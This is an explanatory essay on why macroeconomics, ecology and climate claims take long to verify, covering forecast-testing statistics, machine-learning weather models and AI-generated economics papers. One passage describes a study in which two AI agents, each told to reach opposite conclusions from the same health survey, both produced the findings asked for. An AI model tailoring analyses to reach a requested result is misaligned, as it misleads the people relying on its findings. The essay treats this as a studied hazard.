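# Why macroeconomics, ecology and other observational sciences resist fast verification

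## What makes a scientific claim quick or slow to check?

An observational science is one that must learn mainly from what happens anyway, because its practitioners can rarely intervene on the system they study. Macroeconomics, the study of whole economies through quantities such as output, prices and employment, is an example. Climate science and much of ecology are others. Researchers in these fields produce theories and models as readily as anyone else, but verification, in the broad sense of finding out whether a claim or model is right, usually takes them far longer. (People who build simulations often use the word more narrowly, for checking that a program solves its equations correctly.)

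Mathematical claims are among the quickest to check. Once someone has written a proof in a formal language, a program called a proof assistant checks every step against fixed logical rules, often within minutes. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, ranks checks on eight levels by how hard it is to get false results past them. Formal proof checking comes first, followed by tests that a computer can run, then physical instruments and simulators. Human expert judgment ranks sixth and an AI model's own opinion last. After a formal proof passes, almost the only remaining question is whether the formal statement matches the theorem the mathematician had in mind.

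After more than 400 studies, the size of the economic effect of a one-percentage-point rise in a central bank's interest rate is still uncertain by a factor of two or more. *The Effects of Monetary Policy* (2004), a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies), found that published estimates for output and prices varied widely. Differences in method explained part of the variation but left much of it unexplained. For *The overstated effects of conventional monetary policy on output and prices* (2025), Enzinger, Gechert and colleagues gathered 146,463 estimates from 409 studies. The average peak fall in output was 1.0 percent, according to *An Analysis of Monetary Policy Evidence and Theory through Meta-Analyses* (2025). But the literature over-represented large effects, and after correcting for that, Enzinger and colleagues concluded that output was unlikely to fall by more than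 0.5 percent and prices by more than 0.25 percent.

A *model* is a set of equations or rules that represents a system, such as an equation that predicts next year's unemployment from this year's interest rate. A *forecast* is a statement about an outcome nobody knows yet, such as that unemployment will average 4.5 percent next year. A *counterfactual* is what would have happened under other conditions, such as what unemployment would have been in 2023 if the American central bank had left its interest rate near zero. An *out-of-sample prediction* is a prediction of data that nobody used to build or choose the model. For example, an economist might fit an equation to data up to 2010 and then use it to predict 2011 to 2020.

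A causal effect is *identified* if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one answer. Central banks tend to raise rates when they expect inflation, so if prices then rise, the price record alone cannot show whether the policy failed or the bank correctly anticipated the inflation. In *What are the effects of monetary policy on output?*, Uhlig showed how much the answer can depend on the assumptions. When he restricted the direction in which prices, bank reserves and the policy rate could move after a tightening, but left the response of output unrestricted, the estimated effect on output was ambiguous.

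### Six properties that set the pace

The time needed to check a claim depends partly on the number of independent outcomes required and the delay before each one. A fair test needs more than one outcome, because a single success may be luck. If each forecast looks *h* years ahead and a new independent outcome arrives every *s* years, a test requiring *n* outcomes takes about *h* + (*n* − 1)*s* years.

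Suppose a test needs *n* = 50 independent outcomes, a number chosen only for illustration. If weather errors at one place become roughly independent after three days, a forecaster who predicts one day ahead has fifty outcomes in about five months, and can get them sooner by scoring many distant places at once. Economists who forecast national output a year ahead get only about one independent outcome a year, even if they forecast every quarter, because the forecasts overlap. The same test therefore takes them about fifty years. The United States had twelve recessions between 1948 and 2020, or about one every six and a half years, so waiting for fifty would take more than three centuries.

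Claims are quicker to check when researchers can intervene, because they can produce outcomes instead of waiting for them. Random assignment also lets them separate a treatment's effect from the effects of whatever else was happening at the time. Stable systems are easier to study too, because old outcomes remain relevant. Air obeys the same physics as it did in 1950, but the American economy of 1950 had fixed exchange rates, strong unions and no internet, and economists can reasonably disagree about how much of the evidence from that period applies today.

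A claim is also slower to check when it can change the system it describes. A weather forecast doesn't affect the storm, but a widely believed forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure by prompting depositors to withdraw their money. Finally, checking is quicker when researchers agree on how to measure success. Weather forecasters can agree in advance to use the average squared error in temperature. Ecologists who ask whether a nature reserve works may count species, weigh plants or track one rare bird, and reach different answers.

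The ratings below are rough judgements, not measurements, and a specialist would shift some of them.

| Field | Independent outcomes | Delay | Ability to intervene | Stability | Effect of the claim on the system | Agreement on success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily weather | Very many | Hours to two weeks | Almost none | High | Almost none | High |
| Seasonal climate | Few: one of each season a year | Months | None | Fairly high | Almost none | Fairly high |
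| Long-run climate | Very few: one planet, one warming | Decades | No controlled trials | Fixed physics, but conditions outside the modern record | Slow, through emissions policy | High for global temperature, lower for regional rainfall |
| Macroeconomics | Few, and countries move together | Quarters to years | Rare, and seldom at random | Low | Strong | Moderate for forecasts, low for policy effects |
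| Ecology | Many small plots, few whole ecosystems | A season to decades | Good on plots, poor at large scale | Variable | Usually weak | Low |
| Financial markets | Very many prices, strongly correlated | Seconds to years | Little | Low | Very strong | High for returns, disputed once risk enters |

No single factor explains why some sciences can check their claims faster than others. Neither weather forecasters nor climate scientists can experiment on the atmosphere, but forecasters can check their methods against the weather within a season or two, which is part of the reason they could accept machine-learning models within a few years. Financial markets have abundant data and very short delays, but claims about them are still hard to settle because traders who learn of a profitable pattern trade on it until it shrinks. Macroeconomics does badly on almost every factor. Ecology is unusual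 because ecologists can fence off a plot and run a proper controlled experiment, but they then face an argument about whether the plot resembles the forest.

### Forecast, intervention, mechanism

How long a check takes also depends on what someone claims about the model. They may claim that it forecasts well, that it correctly predicts the effect of an intervention such as a tax cut or a deer cull, or that its account of how causes produce effects is true. People easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one need not support the others.

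A good predictor need not be a cause. A falling barometer is sound evidence that a storm is coming, and pushing the needle back up will not stop it. In the United States, short-term interest rates have often risen above long-term ones before a recession. A model built on that gap might forecast recessions well and still give no guide to what would happen if the central bank forced the gap to close. (Economists have a further reason for caution, known as the Lucas critique: people may change their behaviour when policy changes, and the fitted relation may change with it.)

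Researchers can know what effect an intervention has without knowing how it works. Doctors gave aspirin for pain for about seventy years before John Vane showed its mechanism in 1971. Knowing the mechanism also does not guarantee a useful forecast. Geologists know that slipping faults cause earthquakes, but they cannot predict the day of the next one.

Ding and colleagues give a cleaner case from physics. Some AI systems search for equations that fit measurements, and researchers then test each equation on data that the search did not use. Passing this test shows that an equation predicts well, but not whether it is the law of nature or one of many expressions that happen to fit the sample. Ding and colleagues complain that authors habitually let the credibility of the best-checked part of a result carry over to the interpretation presented with it.

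Checking a forecast requires outcomes and a scoring rule but no experiment, so it matters little that the forecaster cannot intervene. Checking a claim about an intervention requires an experiment or a convincing substitute. The table's high marks for daily weather therefore apply to forecasts, and a claim that seeding clouds increases rainfall would get much lower marks.

### Cheap analysis and the cost of checking it

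Until very recently, an empirical economics paper took a trained economist several months to produce, which limited how many claims anyone had to check. In August 2026, the Harvard economist Jason Furman built a system to see how much of that work AI could do alone. He explains in *AI-Generated Economics Papers* that a user types a topic, often a single line, and the AI model Claude then finds a question, reads the literature, gathers data, runs the analysis, writes the paper and puts it through simulated referees. One of the five papers he has posted uses permit records from 182 American counties to test whether a first data centre raises local electricity prices, and finds no detectable change for households over six years.

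Furman (2026) reports in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* that an AI system for writing economics papers takes two to ten hours per run. In *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman*, Furman (2026) told the podcast host Scott Wallsten that he had typed one sentence about Britain's minimum wage that morning, then taught a class and had lunch while the system worked. Wallsten asked how anyone will decide which studies to believe if every side in a debate can get one overnight.

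In *AI economic research is getting really good*, Irwin (2026) quotes Furman as saying that "any idiot could write 300 papers a year now" and that they would be factually correct, but that the best humans remain more creative. On his page about the experiment, Furman is more cautious, saying that nobody has verified the papers and that they may contain mistakes. The other policy economists whose replies Irwin (2026) collected in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* mostly ask whether a machine can judge the mood of a White House meeting and where senior economists will come from if nobody hires junior ones. They don't dispute that AI makes the analysis easy to produce.

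A paper can look competent and still be wrong. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, reproduces figures from *The Economist* on 1,000 policy papers that a University of Zurich project generated with AI. An automated checker found errors in all of them and at least one severe error in 842. A separate review of 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals found a grave error in one in ten. The two reviews used different checkers, so their error rates are not readily comparable, and the Zurich papers date from January to April 2026, before Furman built his system. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, estimates that AI writing appears in 25 to 50 percent of economics working papers, but finds that the number of working papers has grown unevenly and that submissions have risen less dramatically.

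Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, modelled what happens if writing keeps getting easier while readers' attention stays fixed. Each author has a reputation ρ, the probability that a paper of theirs is correct. A reader who uses a result gains *V* if it is correct and loses *D* if it is wrong, and checking takes effort valued at *c*. Ignoring a paper yields 0, trusting it yields ρ*V* − (1 − ρ)*D*, and checking it yields ρ*V* − *c*. Checking is therefore the best choice only when ρ lies between *c*/*V* and 1 − *c*/*D*.

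With *V* = 1 and *D* = 2, readers check authors whose reputation lies between 0.2 and 0.9 if the checking cost, *c*, is 0.2. The range narrows to between 0.5 and 0.75 when *c* is 0.5, and disappears when *c* reaches two-thirds. When papers take less effort to write, *c* rises because more papers compete for the same hours. In the limit, readers trust everyone with a reputation above two-thirds, ignore everyone below it, and check close to 0% of papers. The range widens again if AI reduces the effort of checking proportionally faster than the effort of writing.

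AI may be making one kind of checking faster. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured the share of errors that AI systems catch in policy-evaluation papers. It rose from around 30 percent to 99 percent in about eighteen months, though the top figure is for papers with a single error and performance drops when there are several. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model rerun the data and code behind 4,452 articles in leading economics journals, more than any team of human referees could have handled. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. In 963 of the 1,908 articles tested for fragility, removing one unit of data moved a reported estimate by more than 100 percent.

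But these tools test whether a paper's numbers and conclusions follow from its data and methods, not whether the economy behaves as the paper claims. Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that more analysis cannot settle that second question. When an AI agent writes software, it runs each version against tests, and every failure rules something out. An agent that analyses a fixed dataset can try one specification after another without ruling out anything about the world, and it tends to end up with a larger number of plausible explanations than it started with. Fa and Culjak conclude that claims in hard-to-verify fields have to be tested against nature, through experiments, controls and independent replications.

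In one demonstration, two agents analysed the same American health survey from 2017–2018. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no such link. Both had to make defensible choices, and both found what they were told to find. The first reported that an extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre went with a depression score 0.045 points lower (95 percent interval 0.023 to 0.068 lower). The second reported essentially no difference, but on the same scale its interval runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. The agents therefore reached opposite conclusions from statistically compatible results. This is fairly good evidence that a significance test on one dataset settles little, though weaker evidence than it seems that data can support any conclusion.

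They propose having agents try to refute a claim before anyone publishes it, and eventually giving those agents automated laboratories. Macroeconomists have no laboratory to automate, and verification remains a bottleneck even in fields that do. In *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a roadmap for automated experimental research, Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) judge that verifying a candidate discovery is now harder than producing one.

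Fa and Culjak probably overstate the case for experiments, though. Astronomers tested the theory of gravity without perturbing a comet's orbit. They predicted that Halley's comet would return, and it did. New observations can count against a model just as an experiment can, if the modeller had no access to them when building the model. Schwartz and colleagues mention a project in which Muravyev used a language model to reconstruct the main results of 1,328 finance articles and then re-estimated 1,005 of them on market data from after the original sample period. That data did not exist when the original authors chose their samples.

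## Why were machine-learning weather models accepted within a few years?

In November 2022, researchers at the Chinese company Huawei announced a machine-learning model that beat the leading physics-based forecast in tests on past weather. That forecast came from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation. In February 2025, ECMWF began using its own machine-learning model for daily forecasts alongside its physics-based one. Forecasters had accepted the fairly narrow claim that machine-learning models predict the weather well.

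### How a learned model makes a forecast

A conventional forecast starts from an estimate of the current weather and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. A purely learned model replaces these equations with a neural network trained on decades of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with short forecasts from a physics-based model. Most developers use ERA5, ECMWF's hourly global reanalysis.

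Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) trained GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, on weather data from 1979 to 2017. GraphCast takes global weather maps for the present and six hours earlier and predicts the map for six hours ahead. Each map holds 227 quantities, such as temperature and wind at various heights, at 1,038,240 grid points. The model then uses its prediction as the latest map and predicts the next one. Forty steps produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip.

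Errors can build up when a model uses its own output as input. Lam and colleagues therefore trained GraphCast first on single steps and then on chains of up to twelve, which penalised errors three days ahead as well as six hours ahead. In *Pangu-Weather* (2022), Bi, Xie and colleagues at Huawei trained separate networks to forecast 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead, so a seven-day forecast needs seven 24-hour steps instead of 28 six-hour steps.

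*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes a weather model that estimates probabilities. The model forecasts in twelve-hour steps. At each step, it refines random noise into one possible next state of the atmosphere, given the two states before it. Different noise gives a different forecast, so fifty runs produce an ensemble of fifty forecasts. If a storm reaches the coast in ten of them, the estimated chance of landfall is 20 percent.

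### How forecasters score the result

Root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, with each grid point weighted by the area it represents. The anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) compares departures from normal. If *f* is the forecast, *o* the outcome and *c* the average weather for that place and date, then

ACC = Σ(*f* − *c*)(*o* − *c*) / √[Σ(*f* − *c*)² × Σ(*o* − *c*)²]

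A perfect forecast has an anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) of 1. According to ECMWF, a forecast with an ACC of 0.5 has errors as large as those from predicting the average weather. ACC and root mean square error (RMSE) detect different faults. A model that always gets the pattern of warm and cold right but predicts only half of each departure from average has a perfect ACC and a poor RMSE.

Forecasters score ensembles with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It equals the average distance between the members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two members drawn at random. Lower scores are better. Suppose half the members predict 18°C, half predict 22°C, and the temperature turns out to be 20°C. On average, the members miss by 2 degrees and two random members differ by 2 degrees, so the score is 2 − ½ × 2 = 1. If every member had predicted 22°C, the score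 would have been 2. Exaggerating the spread doesn't help, because over many forecasts it increases the first term by more than the amount subtracted.

A scorecard lists results by variable, height and lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks), which makes it hard to call a model better on the basis of one favourable measure. Lam and colleagues compared 69 combinations of variable and height at 20 lead times, for a total of 1,380 targets.

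### How much evidence a month provides

A centre that issues two global forecasts a day issues about 60 a month. GraphCast's scorecard covers 69 weather variables, counting each pressure level separately, at 20 lead times, and its grid has 1,038,240 points. Each forecast therefore yields about 1.4 billion pairs of forecast and outcome, and a month of forecasts yields about 86 billion.

Most of these pairs add little new information. Neighbouring grid points usually lie in the same weather system, so a forecast that puts a low-pressure system too far east is wrong at thousands of points at once. Forecasts made twelve hours apart start from similar weather and tend to share their errors. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. To estimate it, Lam and colleagues reduced each forecast to a single global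 error and measured how strongly the difference between the two models' errors correlated from one forecast to the next. If this correlation multiplies the standard error by *k*, then *n* forecasts have an effective sample size of *n*/*k*². For the 730 forecasts from 2018, it ranged from 16 to 501, depending on the target. Many of the lowest values came from the stratosphere, where conditions change slowly.

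A month of data would have been enough to show GraphCast's advantage on many targets, because the advantage was so large. One standard guide to large-scale weather is the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly five and a half kilometres up. In two-day forecasts of a closely related measure, GraphCast's error over the year was 20.6 standard errors lower than that of ECMWF's best single forecast. With a twelfth of the data, that figure would shrink by a factor of √12, to about 6, which is still above the usual threshold for statistical significance of about 2.

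Machine-learning weather models won acceptance quickly partly because their improvements were large, and large improvements take less time to confirm. *Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores* (2015), an ECMWF memorandum, puts the smallest detectable change in five-day forecast scores at about 1 percent with 60 forecasts. Many useful upgrades to physics-based models improve scores by less than 0.5 percent. GraphCast led by 7 to 14 percent on the 500-hectopascal measure. A model with a lead of half a percent might have needed several more months of testing.

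### From first results to daily service

Bi and colleagues recall that other researchers had expected AI to need "a number of fundamental breakthroughs" before it could overtake physics-based forecasting. Pangu-Weather's five-day error on the 500-hectopascal measure was 296.7, 11 percent lower than the 333.7 for ECMWF's model. GraphCast followed in December 2022 and beat ECMWF's single forecast on 90.3 percent of its 1,380 targets. Both models appeared in leading journals in 2023. In December 2023, Price and colleagues reported that GenCast had a better continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) than ECMWF's 50-member ensemble on 97.4 percent of 1,320 targets. By June 2025, GenCast was the baseline against which *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) compared a newer model, FGN.

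The early results were backtests, which treat past outcomes as if they were unknown. Lam and colleagues set aside the years 2018 to 2021 and did not look at them until they had fixed GraphCast's design. They also had to avoid accidentally giving GraphCast data from the future. An ERA5 map for midnight or noon uses observations made up to nine hours later, whereas the starting point of an ECMWF forecast uses only three hours of later data. They therefore started GraphCast from the 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. ERA5 maps, which also use only three hours of later data.

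ECMWF then used its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) to forecast weather that had not yet happened. After an experimental phase, the system became operational on 25 February 2025 (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025). An ensemble version followed in July (*Beyond Resolution*, 2025). As of late 2026, ECMWF runs learned and physics-based ensembles side by side. National weather services help develop the software behind AIFS, and a pilot lets public institutions run AI forecasts on desktop-like machines (Remete, *Forecast-in-a-Box*, 2026).

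### Objections and tests

Training on squared error rewards blurred forecasts. If the wind will be either 0 or 20 metres per second with equal probability, forecasting 10 always gives a squared error of 100, while forecasting 20 gives either 0 or 400, an average of 200. The best-scoring forecast is therefore a wind speed that will not occur. To check whether GraphCast had won by smoothing, Lam and colleagues blurred each model's forecasts with the filter that most improved its scores, and GraphCast still won on 88 percent of targets. GenCast largely removed the problem, since its individual forecasts stay about as detailed as ERA5 even fifteen days ahead.

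Averaging can also produce physically inconsistent weather. When a strong wind is equally likely to blow from the east or the west, the average of the two is no wind. Price and colleagues found that GraphCast substantially underestimated wind speeds, while GenCast showed little bias. Accurate AI models can still miss the butterfly effect, the growth of tiny disturbances into large ones. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) asks whether this is a feature or a bug. Missing the effect is a minor fault in a forecast of next week's temperature, but a serious one in a model used to study how disturbances grow.

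Weather that is missing from the training data is a harder problem. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) defines grey swans as extreme events that are plausible but have never been observed. In 2025, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues simulated the problem by removing all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above from the training data of a model called FourCastNet, then testing it on Category 5 storms. Its scores for global weather barely changed, but it could not forecast the strongest storms accurately. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill there, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere. A model can therefore score well globally and still have a dangerous fault, because violent storms occupy so few of the grid points.

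In 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking extremes better than AI models did. But Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared AI ensembles with physics-based ensembles and found that the AI models forecast record-breaking heat better in every region and at every lead time examined. Station observations confirmed the result. Wessel and colleagues attribute many of the earlier findings to comparisons between single forecasts of different quantities. For example, a model trained to predict the average outcome will seldom predict a record.

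Tests on cyclones gave similar results. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) finds that, for 178 tropical cyclones, the operational AI models outperformed ECMWF's ensemble by more near the cyclones than across the globe. These results answer much of the objection, but probably not all of it, because a heat record may exceed the old one by only a fraction of a degree, whereas FourCastNet had to forecast storms far stronger than any in its training data.

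Learned models also depend on the physics-based systems they compete with. ERA5 comes from a physics-based model, and each AIFS forecast starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere that ECMWF makes by blending observations with a short physics-based forecast (data assimilation). ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that forecasts directly from the latest 30 hours of observations, supplied in six-hour blocks, without using ERA5 or data assimilation. The prototype now runs daily in real time, but uses only some of the available observations.

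### The same atmosphere at longer range

Because the physics stays the same, comparing forecasts at different ranges shows how much the horizon alone affects verification.

| Forecast range | What forecasters score | Forecasts a year | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 days | Weather at a given hour | About 730 | Equivalent to 16 to 501 forecasts in the 2018 GraphCast test |
| 3 to 4 weeks | Weekly averages | 52 | A few episodes of the patterns that make prediction possible |
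| Next season | Three-month averages | 12, with overlapping targets | One of each season |

After about two weeks, a weather forecast has lost most of the information in its starting conditions. The remaining skill comes largely from slow patterns such as the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of tropical cloud and rain that drifts eastward over one to two months. Some also comes from sudden stratospheric warmings, in which the winter winds high above the pole break down. These events happen a few times a year at most, so one year of tests is not enough to judge forecasts at this range.

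Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*, kept five years, 2007 to 2011, out of the training data for ECMWF's first learned model at this range. This made the test better but left the model less weather to learn from. Even five years contained only four sudden warmings, too few for firm conclusions, so the researchers counted warmings that arose within the forecasts and found 112 from the learned model and 98 from the physics-based one. These larger counts show that the two models behave alike, but they add no observed warmings to check the forecasts against. The learned model also predicted the cloud component of the Madden–Julian Oscillation for 33 days, against 25 for the physics-based model, although the researchers warn that this lead may depend on the period tested.

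In August 2025 ECMWF launched the AI Weather Quest, a live competition in which teams submit forecasts every week for three and four weeks ahead. For temperature, pressure and rainfall, they give the probability that the outcome will fall in each fifth of its historical range. Assigning 20 percent to every fifth scores zero, and a perfect forecast scores 1. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that five models scored above zero at both lead times in the first thirteen-week period, and seven in the second. *AI Weather Quest at mid-year* (Loegel, Talib and colleagues, 2026) records 35 teams in the first period and 37 in the second.

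The winner, MicroDuet, uses machine learning to correct ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 0.06 to 0.07 for rainfall in the first period, when the forecasts of all six competing weather centres scored below zero. Over both periods, MicroDuet beat ECMWF's model by a statistically significant margin for every variable and lead time. Half a year was therefore enough to confirm a large improvement, but not to rank closer rivals. Over 29 weeks, ECMWF's own machine-learning entry finished only narrowly ahead of its physics-based model, and Schloer and colleagues describe the two models' scores as comparable.

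Seasonal forecasters have even fewer outcomes to check their forecasts against, and climate projections, which look decades ahead, are harder still to check. Siegert, Bellprat and colleagues explain in *Detecting Improvements in Forecast Correlation Skill* that researchers often judge a system by the correlation between its past forecasts and what happened. Suppose a winter forecast has a correlation of 0.5 over thirty winters. If the winters are independent, the 95 percent interval for its true correlation runs from about 0.17 to 0.73, so the forecast could be anything from nearly useless to very good. Researchers can add older winters through backtests, but observations were sparser then, and collecting thirty new winters will take until 2056.

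## How long must forecasts run before one economic forecaster is shown to be better?

It usually takes decades to show that one economic forecaster is modestly better than another. Forecasters of national output, like seasonal weather forecasters, have few outcomes to check their forecasts against, and the improvements they hope to detect are small compared with the noise. Most economists would be pleased with a model that cut the mean squared error (MSE) by 20 percent, but with quarterly forecasts, a reliable test of that advantage takes between 34 and 161 years, depending mainly on how closely the two forecasters' errors move together.

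### The Diebold–Mariano test

Suppose a survey of professional forecasters has predicted inflation with a mean squared error of 1.80, while forecasts inferred from bond prices have a mean squared error of 1.92. This gap alone doesn't show that the survey is better, because even two equally good forecasters will almost never have exactly the same error. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2012) uses this example to introduce the test that Diebold and Mariano published in 1995, which is now the usual way to compare two economic forecasts.

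It converts each forecast error into a loss, usually by squaring it. The *loss differential* is the first forecaster's loss minus the second's in the same period:

*D*ₜ = *e*₁ₜ² − *e*₂ₜ²

If the first forecaster misses growth by 2 percentage points and the second by 1, the differential for that quarter is 4 − 1 = 3. The null hypothesis is that the expected differential is zero. To test it, a researcher divides the average differential by its standard error:

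DM = average of *D*ₜ / standard error of that average

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the two-sided 5 percent level.

The calculation needs only the forecast errors, so it works for secret models, surveys and hunches. Its one assumption is that the loss differential has a stable mean, variance and pattern of correlation over time. Diebold thinks this is often close enough to the truth, partly because a shock that worsens both forecasts may cancel out of the difference. It is still a strong assumption over thirty years, because a model that forecasts better than its rival when inflation is low and worse when inflation is high has no fixed advantage to detect.

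### How many forecasts the test needs

*Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers often aim for 80 percent. Let *d* be the true mean of the loss differential and *s* its standard deviation. With *n* independent forecasts, the standard error of the average is *s*/√*n*, so the DM statistic centres on *d*√*n*/*s* and varies around that centre with a standard deviation of about 1. A normal variable falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its centre one time in five. To exceed 1.96 four times in five, the statistic must therefore centre on 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80:

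*d*√*n*/*s* = 2.80, so *n* = 7.85 (*s*/*d*)²

If *d* is a quarter of *s*, the test needs about 126 independent forecasts, or about 31 years of quarterly forecasts. If *d* is a tenth of *s*, it needs about 785, or 196 years. At one independent forecast a day, 785 would take just over two years.

These ratios are realistic for economics. Suppose both forecasters' errors are normally distributed and independent from one quarter to the next, and the second forecaster's MSE is 20 percent lower. If the two forecasters' errors are uncorrelated, *d*/*s* is 0.11 and the test needs about 644 quarters, or 161 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, *d*/*s* rises to 0.24 and the test needs about 135 quarters, or 34 years.

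Correlated errors make it easier to detect which forecaster is better, because much of the shared error drops out of the difference. When oil prices jump, for example, both forecasters miss in the same direction. The cancellation is imperfect because the errors are squared before they are subtracted. In an ordinary quarter, errors of 1 and 0.5 points give a difference of 0.75 in squared error. In a crisis, errors of 8 and 7 points give a difference of 15, so that quarter counts as much as twenty ordinary ones.

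Loss differentials in successive quarters are often correlated too, which lengthens the wait. If each differential has a correlation of *r* with the one before, and the correlation fades geometrically, *n* forecasts carry about as much information as *n*(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*) independent ones. With *r* = 0.5, that is a third as many, so the 31-year test takes about 94 years.

Persistent errors can make a bad forecast harder to reject than a mediocre one. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, compared a simple statistical forecast of euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2 percent. The constant forecast was less accurate at short horizons, but the test could not reject equal accuracy. When inflation stays away from 2 percent for years, a constant forecast repeats nearly the same error every month, so each additional month adds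 little independent evidence. They also found that above a certain level of persistence, the test loses all power to detect a difference in accuracy and starts rejecting equal accuracy when it is true.

### Ashley's simulations

Anyone who tests a model on held-out data has to decide how much to hold out. To answer this, Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, simulated a million pairs of error series from two equally accurate forecasters, choosing how strongly the errors correlated between the forecasters and from one period to the next. For each pair, he divided one forecaster's error variance by the other's. This amounts to the ratio of their mean squared errors (MSEs) because the simulated errors average zero. When the forecasters are equally accurate, this ratio exceeds the critical ratios below only 5 percent of the time.

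| Correlation between forecasters | Correlation from one period to the next | 20 periods | 40 periods | 80 periods | 160 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.16 | 1.70 | 1.45 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.96 | 1.59 | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.27 | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.52 | 1.35 | 1.23 | 1.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.04 | 1.81 | 1.58 | 1.40 |

If two forecasters' errors are uncorrelated, a 20 percent cut in mean squared error (a ratio of 1.25 between the larger and the smaller) is not significant even after 160 quarters, or forty years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9 and no persistence, the cut becomes significant soon after 40 quarters, but with strong persistence it is again not significant after 160. Ashley concluded that detecting a 20 percent reduction typically takes more than 100 observations, and that fewer than 40 are unlikely to be adequate for anything. *Non-nested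 Model Selection/Validation*, a companion paper, reports that researchers had typically held out only 5 to 20 observations for testing.

Even these figures understate how long forecasts must run. A model whose true advantage exactly equals the critical ratio will pass only about half the time, and Ashley's test looks for improvement in one direction only. For these reasons, the power formula gives 135 quarters where his table implies about 45. His results also depend on how often large errors occur. When the forecasters' errors were unrelated, drawing them from a distribution with fatter tails raised the critical ratio at 80 periods from 1.45 to 1.81, but the ratio barely changed when the errors were highly correlated.

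Ashley then turned to real forecasts. Over 96 quarters from 1975 to 1998, a simple time-series model of American stock prices had an MSE 16 percent below that of a no-change forecast. The Diebold–Mariano test gave a significance level of 6 percent, so even with 24 years of data the difference narrowly missed significance at the 5 percent level. In the other example, the MSEs of two wheat-market models differed by 19 percent over only 16 quarters, and the difference looked significant because the models' errors had a correlation of 0.99. But both models made an unusually large error in one quarter of 1996, and without that quarter the difference was 15 percent and no longer significant at the 5 percent level.

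### Recessions

Many people who use economic forecasts care more about warnings of a recession than about ordinary quarters, and recessions are rare. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private organisation, keeps the standard chronology of American recessions. Its *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions* lists twelve since 1948, or thirteen if the count includes the one from February to October 1945. The latest lasted from February to April 2020.

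The count of recessions can lag behind events because the NBER's dating committee waits until it is confident that a recession has occurred (*Business Cycle Dating*). There was no obvious sign of a new recession in late 2026. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) put third-quarter output growth at an annual rate of 4.2 percent, although consumption had been flat for two months.

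Suppose one forecaster predicted eight of the twelve recessions and a rival predicted five of those eight. Only the three recessions on which they differed help show which is better, and if two equally good forecasters differed on three recessions, the same one would be right all three times in a quarter of cases. Leaving false alarms aside, significance at the 5 percent level requires at least six recessions that one forecaster caught and the other missed, and none that only the other caught. At the post-war rate, six recessions take about 39 years.

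Showing that forecasters in general miss recessions takes much less evidence than showing that one forecaster is better than another. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examined forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014, using both the consensus, which is the average of private forecasts, and forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). It counted a recession whenever a country's output fell over a calendar year, which gave 153 recessions. In the other 1,153 country-years, a forecast of recession would have been a false alarm.

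| Date of forecast | Recessions expected by the consensus | False alarms by the consensus | Recessions expected by the IMF | False alarms by the IMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 17 | 11 |
| April of the recession year | 84 | 27 | 81 | 24 |
| October of the recession year | 118 | 33 | 113 | 27 |

Forecasts made in the April before a recession typically predicted growth of about 3 percent, which on average was almost six points too high. An and colleagues suggest that forecasters may lack the information to do better, may lose more reputation from a false alarm than they gain from a correct call, or may revise their views too slowly. They found a similar pattern before booms, which they take as some support for the idea that forecasters lack information.

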